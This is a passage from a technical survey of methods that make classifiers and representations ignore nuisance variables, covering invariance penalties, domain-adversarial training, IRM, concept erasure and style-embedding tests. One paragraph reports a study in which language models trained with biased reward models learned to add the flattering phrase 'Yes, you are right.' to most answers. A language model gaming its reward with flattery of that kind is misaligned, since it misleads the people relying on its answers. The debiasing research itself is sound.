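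Independence can establish a weaker kind of invariance, which requires only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when z changes, among inputs that share certain observed characteristics. XOR satisfies it even though every individual prediction changes. Fawkes and Evans show that this weaker property is equivalent to conditional independence if the shared characteristics form a valid adjustment set. A set is valid if holding it fixed removes every non-causal association between z and the prediction without blocking any of z's effect.

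In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this weaker invariance when the causal graph is known and the random influences on certain variables can be recovered from the data. In their main example, a deterministic predictor can meet the condition exactly only by using variables that z does not affect. They train with a penalty that approximates the condition, and in simulations, where they could compute the counterfactuals, the penalty closely tracked how much predictions varied with z. But they acknowledge that counterfactual invariance generally cannot be tested with observational data. An experimenter who can produce both x(z) and x(z′) can compare the predictor's outputs on the two, as tests with edited inputs do.

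### When every part of the input depends on the nuisance

A predictor is always invariant if it uses only variables that z does not affect. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all variables are discrete, every invariant predictor is of this kind in almost all causal models. In those models, if z affects every variable, only constant predictors are invariant.

In the proof, exact invariance of a given function amounts to a polynomial equation in the probabilities that define the model. If such an equation fails for one choice of probabilities, it fails for almost all choices. For any function that depends on a variable affected by z, Fawkes and Evans construct a model in which changing z changes the output, so the equation fails for almost all models.

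Changing the scanner alters the entire X-ray, so if pixels are the variables, the theorem suggests that a classifier can be exactly invariant to the scanner only by ignoring the image. Exceptions are possible. In another example from Fawkes and Evans, x is 0 or 1 at random when z = 0, and setting z = 1 adds 2. This changes x but not its parity, so a predictor that uses only parity is invariant to z. But if setting z = 1 added 3 instead of 2 in 1% of cases, the prediction would change in those cases.

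The flip rate would then be 1%, which may be low enough in practice. Photographs probably resemble this second version. A cow's outline survives most changes of background, but deep snow can hide its legs, and a blurry scanner can erase a faint shadow on the lung. In such cases, exact invariance may be impossible for any useful predictor, but a low flip rate is still achievable. The theorem does not rule this out because it concerns only exact invariance. It also describes models chosen without regard to how cameras and scanners work, and real devices may preserve information that a typical model in the theorem would lose.

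### Training with independence penalties

Veitch and colleagues turn the two kinds of independence into training penalties. For a nuisance with two values, the marginal penalty measures how far the distribution of predictions at z = 0 is from the distribution at z = 1. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label and adds the results. Both measure the distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the averages that any function in a chosen family has under the two distributions. With the family they use, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. Training minimises

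cross-entropy + λ · penalty,

where λ now sets the weight of the penalty. Every training example needs a recorded value of z, but the method does not require counterfactual pairs. Adversarial training can enforce the same independence by other means.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on several text datasets. The most controlled experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, labelled by whether the star rating was high or low. For each review, they drew z at random and added a nonsense suffix that depended on z to very common words, such as "the". They then selected reviews so that z agreed with the label only 30% of the time. Changing the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual pair, because everything else in the review stays the same.

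Reviewers write to explain their ratings, so the label causes the text, and the conditional penalty is the one that matches this causal structure. With this penalty, changing the suffixes changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made predictions less sensitive to the suffixes, but it made them considerably less accurate. This loss of accuracy is consistent with Zhao and Gordon's bound. High ratings made up 30% of the reviews with one suffix and 70% of those with the other, so exact marginal independence would have limited accuracy to 80%.

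A second experiment used the star rating as a measure of sentiment z. In one task, the model had to predict whether readers found a review helpful, so the text caused the label. In the other, it had to predict whether the product was clothing, so the label influenced the text. To change sentiment, the experiment swapped positive and negative adjectives from predefined lists. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these edits in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the category task.

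The researchers also tested the models on data where the association between sentiment and the label differed from training. When sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time in training and 80% of the time in testing, the ordinary model for helpfulness did worse than chance. The matching penalty made accuracy more robust in both tasks but slightly reduced it on data like the training set. The tests are somewhat artificial because the adjective lists capture only part of sentiment, and the researchers varied the threshold for helpful votes by star rating to create the association they wanted.

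They also used MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation words predict contradiction. Annotators had written the second sentence to fit a given label, so the label caused the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, and accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero. They did not edit the sentences in this experiment, so it is evidence of robustness but not of counterfactual invariance.

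Fawkes and Evans's theorem is consistent with these results. It shows that independence alone cannot guarantee a low flip rate, but these models are also trained to predict accurately. A dependence on z XOR u would not improve accuracy in these tasks, so training is unlikely to produce one. Researchers still have to check whether a penalty reduces the flip rate for each model and dataset.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both penalties to reward models, which learn human preferences and then score a language model's responses during training. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. Language models trained with these reward models answered each test question 50 times. The phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.67% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.64%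 with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

Wang and colleagues derived the marginal condition from their own causal diagram. In this experiment, however, the preference determined which response got the phrase, so Veitch and colleagues' theory would favour the conditional penalty. Neither penalty was consistently better in the other experiments. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias more but led to much lower accuracy. On a test of discrimination, the marginal penalty had the lower average score.

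When both versions of an input are available, training can compare them directly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference should matter. Standard reinforcement learning improved response quality but widened the gap between demographic groups. For pairs where race or gender should not matter, they therefore penalised differences in average reward between the two prompts. One version of the method scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, because the demographic wording may affect the reward model's scores. The methods reduced the differences while preserving overall quality. Equal average rewards do not guarantee invariance, however, since two responses can earn the same reward but give different advice.

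### Performance on other data sources

Independence provides a useful guarantee even without invariance. In the family of distributions that Puli and colleagues define, data sources differ only in p_D(z | y). The accuracy of a predictor on source D is

Σ_y p(y) · Σ_z p_D(z | y) · P(f(x) = y | y, z).

If f(x) ⊥ z | y, the last factor is the same for every z and equals P(f(x) = y | y). The probabilities p_D(z | y) then add up to 1 for each label, which leaves

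Σ_y p(y) · P(f(x) = y | y).

This does not depend on the source. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for data from changing sources, gives a similar derivation. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) uses the term "risk invariance" for the corresponding property of the expected loss.

This is why shape predicted the label with 75% accuracy in every source of the noisy coloured digits. The XOR predictor is equally stable, with 50% accuracy in every source, even though changing the colour always changes its prediction. A model can therefore be robust to changes in the correlation between nuisance and label and still fail every test that edits the nuisance in its inputs.

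Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors on any other source with the same causal structure and label frequencies. If the label causes the text, no other condition is needed. If the text causes the label, the association must be purely spurious and must not involve both a common cause and selection. When there is a common cause, its effect on the label must also simply add to the effect of the unaffected part of the text. If clarity mattered more for books than for shoes, for example, the effects would not be additive, and a relation learned mainly from shoe reviews could be wrong for books.

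The best invariant predictor may still be worse than a predictor that uses the nuisance. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case loss if, in addition to the earlier conditions, the association is purely spurious and every value of the nuisance occurs with at least two labels. Under these conditions, any predictor that benefits from the correlation in one source performs worse when the correlation is reversed, as the colour-based predictor does on the noisy coloured digits.

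If the association is not purely spurious, invariance can discard information that would help in every source. Suppose reviewers use "hilarious" in all favourable reviews of comedies and nowhere else, and a model's only input is whether a review contains this word. A review that contains the word always has a high rating, whatever the mix of genres. But the word would not appear if the film had a different genre, so an invariant predictor cannot use it and must give every review the same prediction. If high and low ratings are equally common, that prediction is right half the time. A predictor that outputs "high" only when the word appears is right about every low rating and every high-rated comedy, so it does better in any source that contains high-rated comedies.

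The penalties can also remove information that invariance would allow. If book reviewers write more clearly and more warmly than other reviewers, clarity is correlated with sentiment even though sentiment does not affect it. A predictor based on clarity would be invariant to sentiment, but the marginal penalty would discourage it. Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because they assume that z is independent of the unaffected part except through the association each has with the label.

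## Removing the nuisance from a representation

Independence penalties like those of Veitch and colleagues constrain one predictor, and last-layer retraining leaves the nuisance in r(x). Someone who plans to train many readouts on the same representation may prefer to remove the nuisance from r(x), since no readout can use information that r(x) lacks. The main ways to attempt this are to train the network against a classifier that predicts the nuisance, to require that one readout work well in every environment, and to edit a trained representation so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the nuisance from it.

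### Training against a domain classifier

Developers often have labelled data from one source, such as computer-generated images, but only unlabelled data from the source where they will use the model, such as real photographs. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, treat the source itself, usually called the domain, as the nuisance z. Their network computes r(x) and feeds it both to a readout that predicts the label and to a domain classifier that predicts z. Everything depends on one quantity:

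label loss − λ · domain loss.

Training adjusts r and the readout to reduce this quantity, and the domain classifier to increase it. The domain classifier gets better at recognising the source, while r changes to make the source harder to recognise but keeps the information needed to predict the labels. Ordinary gradient descent can do both if one layer is added between r(x) and the domain classifier. This layer passes r(x) forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back, which pushes r away from whatever helped the domain classifier.

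In a small demonstration, the labelled points formed two interlocking crescents, and the unlabelled points formed the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network got some of the rotated points wrong, while the adversarial network classified both sets perfectly.

The method rests on an older theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out terms for finite samples, it has the form

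error in the new domain ≤ error in the labelled domain + distance between the domains + β,

where β is the lowest total error that any single classifier achieves on the two domains. Adversarial training reduces the labelled error and the distance. It assumes that β stays small, which nobody can check without labels from the new domain.

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that the training itself can make β large. In their example, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. The label is 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½ and 0 otherwise, so a single rule classifies both domains perfectly. The representation r adds 1 to every input from the lower domain and subtracts 1 from every input from the upper one. Both domains then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly,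 and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the upper half of the interval now has label 1 in one domain and label 0 in the other, and the lower half has the opposite labels. Any prediction made from r is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

That example needs an unlucky r. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to every r when the label frequencies differ:

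ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d_y − d_r)².

The left side contains the error rates in the two domains. The right side contains d_y, the distance between the domains' label frequencies, and d_r, the distance between their distributions of r(x). Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound holds whenever d_y is at least d_r.

The bound follows from three facts. A readout cannot make the domains easier to tell apart, so the distance between the two domains' predictions is at most d_r. Within each domain, the distance between the true label frequencies and the predicted ones is at most the square root of the error rate. By the triangle inequality, d_y is at most the sum of these three distances. Therefore √ε₁ + √ε₂ ≥ d_y − d_r. If the labels differ more between domains than r(x) does, the right side is positive, so the readout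 must make errors in at least one domain, and squaring both sides gives the bound.

In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues collected, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, which makes d_y about 0.40. If r(x) had the same distribution at both hospitals, the bound would put the total error at 8% or more, which is a loose limit. With perfect alignment, Zhao and Gordon's result for predictors independent of group membership also applies, and it raises the minimum to 33%. A model that never diagnosed pneumonia would have a total error of 35.4%, so a network that hid the hospital completely could hardly do better than one that ignored the X-ray. Unlike Zhao and Gordon's result, the Jensen–Shannon bound also covers partial alignment, but it gives no useful limit when the label frequencies are equal, as in the example with the two intervals.

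Zhao and colleagues also trained adversarial networks to transfer between three digit datasets with different label frequencies. In all four transfers they tried, accuracy in the new domain rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labelled data kept rising. We would expect this pattern from the bound, but a misalignment like that of the two intervals could also produce it.

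One remedy is to align the domains separately for each label, as the conditional independence penalty does. The overall distributions of r(x) can then differ as much as the label frequencies require. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) takes this approach, after concluding that plain alignment is fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. The difficulty is that the developer doesn't have labels for the new domain.

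### One readout for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built the coloured digits, does not require anyone to name the nuisance. It uses labelled data from several environments to search for a representation on which the same readout is optimal in all of them. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the best readout of colour is more confident in the second. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, so the same readout of shape is optimal in each.

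Training for the worst environment would not have this effect. Arjovsky and colleagues show that it amounts to training on some weighted mixture of the environments, and colour predicts the label better than shape does in any mixture of these two.

Finding the best readout for every candidate representation is impractical, so in practice IRM minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²],

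where Rₑ is the loss in environment e and w multiplies the predictor's score. The slope is zero if making the predictor slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. Take a predictor that scores images by colour, with the log-odds of 1.73 that suit the two environments combined. The best multiplier for it is 0.80 in one environment and 1.27 in the other, so both slopes are nonzero. A predictor that scores images by shape, with log-odds of 1.10, has a best multiplier of 1 in both and incurs no penalty. The penalty is only a partial check, since it tests nothing except rescaling, and Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor which is not invariant may also pass.

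On the coloured digits, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only greyscale images.

IRM assumes that the signal has the same relation to the label in every environment. The X-rays violate this assumption too, because pneumonia rates differ so much that the best readout of a lung shadow differs between the two hospitals. IRM also does not force the representation to discard the nuisance when the signal determines the label. If the digits' labels had no random flips, a representation of both shape and colour would satisfy IRM, because a readout that uses only shape would be optimal in every environment.

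#### How many environments it takes

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds the invariant predictor if the number of environments grows with the input dimension, although two were enough in their experiments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a more precise threshold for data whose features follow a different Gaussian distribution for each label. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while d nuisance features have a relation that changes between environments. If there are more than d environments, IRM recovers the invariant predictor, except in degenerate cases. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses the nuisance features satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so IRM does not select the invariant one.

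A nuisance can pass the test. Suppose the background of an animal photograph has a greenness and a brightness, each varying randomly around its average with variance 1. For cows, the averages are 2 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 2 in the other. For penguins, they have the opposite sign. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for penguins in both environments, with the same spread. The same readout of the sum is therefore optimal in both, and adding the sum to a representation of the animal lowers the loss. In a new environment where the averages change sign, the sum predicts the wrong animal. A third training environment, where both averages are 1 for cows and −1 for penguins, would have ruled out the sum, and no other weighted combination of the two features would be stable across all three.

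The coloured digits are on the favourable side of this threshold because they have two training environments and one nuisance feature, but photographs from a handful of hospitals or cameras probably are not.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the nuisance wherever its values are typical of the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data fall in the typical region, so the IRM penalty is almost zero. But data from a sufficiently different environment fall almost entirely outside that region, and if the nuisance's relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time. This proves that the objective permits this failure, but not that gradient descent would find such a predictor.

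Many environments do not help if the nuisance behaves the same way in all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can then look invariant. If every hospital uses chest tubes, for example, the tube will pass a test for invariance as easily as the collapsed lung.

#### Plain training as a competitor

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether such methods help in practice. Both had also worked on IRM. They built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets that each contain several environments, and trained 45,900 networks, hiding one environment at a time for testing. Every method got the same networks and the same budget for tuning its settings. The table gives accuracy in the hidden environments, for settings chosen on held-out data from the training environments and, in the last column, for settings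 chosen on the hidden environment itself:

| Method | Average of seven datasets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, tuned on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Domain-adversarial, per label | 66.1% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| CORAL (matches means and covariances) | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

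None of the eight alternatives beat plain training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. Plain training also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They attribute this to larger networks, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

IRM had an advantage on the coloured digits only when the settings were tuned on the hidden environment. Models that use colour score better on held-out data from the training environments, so a developer who tunes on those data will choose settings that make IRM ineffective. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

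The benchmark provides less evidence about correlated nuisances than its size suggests. In six of its seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look (photographs versus sketches, for example), and the environment probably helps little in predicting the label. Only the coloured digits dataset reverses a correlation between the nuisance and the label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* does cite some evidence from language, a 2021 case study of natural language inference in which IRM improved little on plain training.

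Since then, newer methods have overtaken plain training, but IRM has not. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists plain training at 83.8%, IRM at 81.1% and several newer methods between 85% and 87%. On another of the datasets, *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 67.6% for plain training, 64.3% for IRM and 68.5% for its own method. With the pretrained network frozen so that only the training objective differed, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 4 points on three datasets.

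Better pretraining may explain much of the recent progress in domain generalization. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, split the DomainBed images by how well the pretrained network had already learned them. Recent methods excelled on the well-learned images, but every method they evaluated did poorly on the rest.

Adding an information bottleneck to IRM has not worked well on these benchmarks either, although it should make IRM drop a redundant nuisance when the signal determines the label. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) found that strengthening the bottleneck could sharply reduce accuracy on PACS, especially when sketches were the hidden environment. A network trained on photographs and paintings can discard the outlines it would need to classify sketches.

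### Erasing a concept from a finished representation

Concept erasure edits the representation r(x) without changing the network that produces it. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) finds the affine edit that changes r(x) least on average while making the edited representation's covariance with z zero. The average representation is then the same for every value of z, and no linear classifier can predict z with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. Fitting the edit requires labels for z, but applying it to new inputs does not.

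*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the general formula. For a nuisance with two values it reduces to

r′ = r − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of r, and the vector c holds the covariance of each coordinate of r with z. The numerator of the fraction is the best linear estimate of z from r, measured from its average. LEACE subtracts a multiple of c in proportion to that estimate. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that a common way of steering generative models, removing a concept's direction from their activations, is the same operation when the activations are standardised.

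#### What erasure does to a correlated signal

The coloured digits without random label flips show the problem. Let r(x) have one coordinate for shape and one for colour, each 1 or −1, and let colour agree with shape in 90% of images. The covariance between shape and colour is 0.8. LEACE sets the colour coordinate to zero and replaces the shape coordinate s with s − 0.8z:

| Shape | Colour | Share of images | Shape coordinate after erasure |
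|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red (1) | 45% | 0.2 |
| 1 | green (−1) | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | red (1) | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | green (−1) | 45% | −0.2 |

LEACE requires zero covariance between the representation and colour. Deleting the colour coordinate would not achieve this, because shape alone predicts colour with 90% accuracy, just as a flawless cow detector predicts grass. To meet the requirement, LEACE has to add colour to the shape coordinate. Recolouring an image did not change this coordinate before the edit, but moves it by 1.6 afterwards. In new data where shape and colour are independent, a linear classifier could read colour from it again.

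The edit also weakens the signal by shrinking the gap between the two shapes from 2 to 0.4 for 90% of the images. If the network measures shape with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, a readout of the shape coordinate is 97.7% accurate before erasure and 69.0% accurate after.

Even the fitting data still contains colour information. The edited coordinate averages zero for both red and green, as LEACE guarantees, but the four values in the table are all different, so a nonlinear readout can recover the colour of every image. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns of this, and adds that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Here, ranking the images by the edited coordinate separates red from green with an AUROC of 0.81.

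LEACE removes a whole direction even when its covariance with the concept is small, so erasing a weakly correlated concept can still remove much of the representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the concept has as many dimensions as the representation. Exact LEACE then reduces the representation to zero, even though the covariances are small.

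Methods that locate the nuisance with a probe have a related problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proves that a probe for one concept is likely to use features of another, even when the concept's own features would be enough. One reason is that training for a large margin favours a short weight vector, and spreading the weight over two correlated features gives a shorter vector than relying on one. Noise can also lead a probe to use both features. If colour and shape are equally noisy in the example's representation, the best linear estimate of colour gives shape about a third as much weight as colour. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes some of the shape information as well.

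*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found signs of such overlap in classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. For classifiers using Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of training. The directions that identified the dataset overlapped with those that identified malicious prompts, and projecting out the dataset directions lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by another 1.75 points. None of the seven remedies tested, including domain-adversarial training, closed the gap.

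#### Newer erasers

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) jointly fits the signal and nuisance directions and keeps them orthogonal, so that the nuisance direction is less likely to capture the signal. Features along orthogonal directions can still be correlated, as shape and colour are here.

SPLINCE, from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), makes the covariance with z zero while keeping the covariance with the label unchanged. In the digits example, the result is again s − 0.8z, multiplied by about 2.8 and spread over both coordinates. This restores the average separation between the shapes, which helps a readout that was trained earlier and will stay fixed. But it magnifies the noise by the same factor, so a newly trained readout would do no better than with LEACE.

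*Erasing the Wrong Thing* explores a larger change, imposing the requirement separately for each label. Among digits of the same shape, the shape coordinate has no covariance with colour, so the edit deletes the colour coordinate and leaves shape intact. Fitting ordinary LEACE to data that has been decorrelated, for example by reweighting, would have the same effect.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that matches the whole distribution of r(x) across the values of z, so that nonlinear classifiers also fail to predict z. When the signal is correlated with z, this more complete erasure does more damage to the signal. If a representation is fully independent of colour, no readout of these digits can exceed 60% accuracy, by the same argument as for predictors independent of colour. In the noise-free example, LEACE leaves shape perfectly readable only because it does not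 fully remove colour.

### What each method has to know

The methods differ in the information they require, which often decides the choice before accuracy does:

| Method | Needed for training or fitting | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | The nuisance's value for every training input | Labels from the new domain |
| IRM | The environment and label of every training input | The identity or value of the nuisance |
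| LEACE | A sample of representations labelled with the nuisance | Task labels, retraining of the network, or the nuisance's value for new inputs |

Aligning or erasing within each label also requires task labels. IRM requires the least knowledge of the nuisance, but someone still has to divide the data into environments across which the nuisance's relation to the label varies.

No amount of labelling can separate signal from nuisance if the two always vary together. When colour matches shape in every image, a representation that hides colour from the domain classifier must hide shape too. IRM does not rule out colour as a predictor, because colour has the same perfect relation to the label in every environment. LEACE replaces the shape coordinate with s − z, which is zero for every image.

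## Counterfactual pairs as a test: the case of writing style

Penalties, domain classifiers and erasers are all meant to make a model ignore a nuisance variable, and counterfactual pairs make it possible to check whether it does. Writing style is a good case study because researchers have tested style models this way for several years and have found problems with both the models and the tests.

### Three tests

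Let x(s, z) be an input with signal s and nuisance z. The *invariance test* compares the model's predictions on x(s, z) and x(s, z′), which should be the same. The *sensitivity test* compares its predictions on x(s, z) and x(s′, z), which should differ. The *conflict test* uses inputs whose signal and nuisance indicate different answers, and checks whether the model's prediction matches the signal or the nuisance.

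Three simple predictors for the coloured digits without random label flips give these results:

| Predictor | Only colour changes | Only shape changes | Shape and colour conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | Same prediction | New prediction | Always right |
| Follows colour | New prediction | Same prediction | Always wrong |
| Always outputs 1 | Same prediction | Same prediction | Right half the time |

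The constant predictor does better than the colour predictor when the two features conflict, but it fails the sensitivity test.

Trained networks can also ignore too much. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) with image classifiers that lose no information and can therefore run backwards. They combined the part of one image's internal code that determines the class with the rest of another image's code, then computed the image that would produce this combination. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it the class of the first. They could do this with almost any image. They blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough features to predict the label but not for using the others. An invariance test would miss this failure, because the network ignores features it should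 use.

Sensitivity also matters for interpreting negative results. *Mind the Style* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to one of two versions of a chatbot with different communication styles. Using a style model, the researchers found no sign that participants had adapted their style to the chatbot's, but they could not tell whether there was no adaptation or the model had failed to detect it.

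Two well-known early examples come from language and vision. Gardner and colleagues (2020) introduced *contrast sets*, which the creators of ten language datasets built by making small edits to their own test examples, usually changing the right answer. Models did markedly worse on the edited examples than on the originals. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape about 96% of the time for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network. The same kinds of test apply to probes, including those meant to detect lies.

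Almost any edit moves a representation's vector a little, so "no change" is rarely a realistic standard. A conflict test can instead compare two movements. Suppose r(x) = (u·s, v·z), where the signal s and the nuisance z are each 1 or −1. Changing the signal moves the vector by 2u, and changing the nuisance moves it by 2v. The test presents an anchor and two candidates, one that shares only its signal and one that shares only its nuisance. The first candidate is closer to the anchor exactly when u is larger than v.

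If v = 0.9u, the representation passes every item, although it is far from invariant. If v = 1.1u, it fails every item, although a linear readout could still recover the signal perfectly. The score therefore depends on which component has more weight.

### Authors who keep to their topics

A style embedding is a representation meant to place texts with a similar style close together, whatever they are about. Style, or how something is said, is the signal, and content is the nuisance. Labels for style are scarce, but millions of online posts come with usernames, so researchers often train style embeddings on authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. This approach relies on each author having a consistent style that differs from other people's. But authors also tend to write about the same topics repeatedly, which makes similar content evidence of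 a shared author.

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much this matters. They built 210,000 training examples from 100 subreddits (communities on the discussion site Reddit). Each example had an anchor post, a second post by the same author and a third by someone else. They made three versions of the examples, drawing the third post at random, from the anchor's subreddit, or from the anchor's conversation, and keeping the first two posts the same. They then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to give posts by the same author similar vectors.

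The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing same-author pairs from different-author pairs. The columns show where the other author's post came from in the test set:

| Other author's post in training | Random | Same subreddit | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on authorship | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

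The model trained on random pairs scored best on random pairs, but its score fell to 0.58 when both authors had written in the same conversation. Training with posts from the same conversation lowered the score on random pairs by 0.08 and made the score nearly constant across the three test sets.

A rule based on content alone could nearly match the trained model on the random test set, where 55% of same-author pairs came from a single subreddit, compared with 2% of different-author pairs. Scoring pairs only by whether they share a subreddit would give an AUROC of ½ + (0.55 − 0.02)/2 ≈ 0.77, and the model's was 0.79. In the same-conversation test set, every different-author pair shares a subreddit, so this rule would score ½ + (0.55 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.28. The model scored well above that, at 0.58, so it had also learned something that distinguishes authors within a conversation.

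Drawing the third post from the same conversation reverses the content cue rather than removing it. Only 27% of same-author pairs come from one conversation, compared with all of the different-author pairs, so a model could learn to treat shared content as a sign of different authors. A perfect detector of shared conversations could use this rule to score about 0.87 on the same-conversation test set, but it would score about 0.37 on the random one. The trained model scored 0.69 and 0.71 respectively, so it can't have relied very heavily on the reversed cue. Some reliance could still go unnoticed, because subreddits probably differ in style as well as topic, which would make random pairs easier to tell apart and could hide a small penalty.

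Some content can also help distinguish authors within a conversation. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the posts probably have different authors.

### Style against content

Two posts in the same conversation rarely say the same thing, so they are not counterfactual pairs. Paraphrases come closer, because they change the style of a sentence but keep its meaning. Wegmann and Nguyen had already used them in a sensitivity test called STEL, introduced in *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021). Each item has two pairs of paraphrases on unrelated subjects. In each pair, one sentence might be formal and the other informal, or one might be more complex, with "became defunct" where the other has "stopped being used". The model has to match sentences across the pairs by style, because the pairs share no content. The items used in 2022 also cover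 contractions, such as "didn't", and digits used for letters, as in "gr8".

Wegmann and colleagues turned these items into a conflict test, STEL-or-Content. Suppose the anchor is "gonna be late, dunno why". One candidate is "that film was kinda dumb", which has the same style and different content. The other is "I will be late, and I do not know why", which has the same content and a different style. The score is the share of items in which the candidate with the same style has the vector closer to the anchor's. These are the scores of RoBERTa before training and of three models trained on triples of posts:

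| Dimension | Items | Before training | Random | Same subreddit | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 815 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Complexity | 815 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Digits for letters | 100 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Contractions | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| All items | 1,830 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Before training, RoBERTa preferred the paraphrase 95% of the time. Training with posts from the same conversation lowered this to 58%, compared with 50% for random choice, so content still outweighed style in most items.

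When scores are this low, a higher score does not necessarily mean a better representation. Replacing every vector with random numbers would raise the overall score to 0.5, higher than that of any model in the table. A model could also score well by placing texts farther apart because they share content. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend considering the result only alongside other tests.

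On the original STEL, where chance is also 0.5, the same-conversation model scored 0.71, so its vectors contain information about style. But untrained RoBERTa scored 0.80, so training removed some of that information. For complexity, the STEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.59. Part of the rise from 0.01 to 0.24 in the conflict test may therefore come from lost information. A preference for style is clear only for formality, since random vectors could not produce a score of 0.69.

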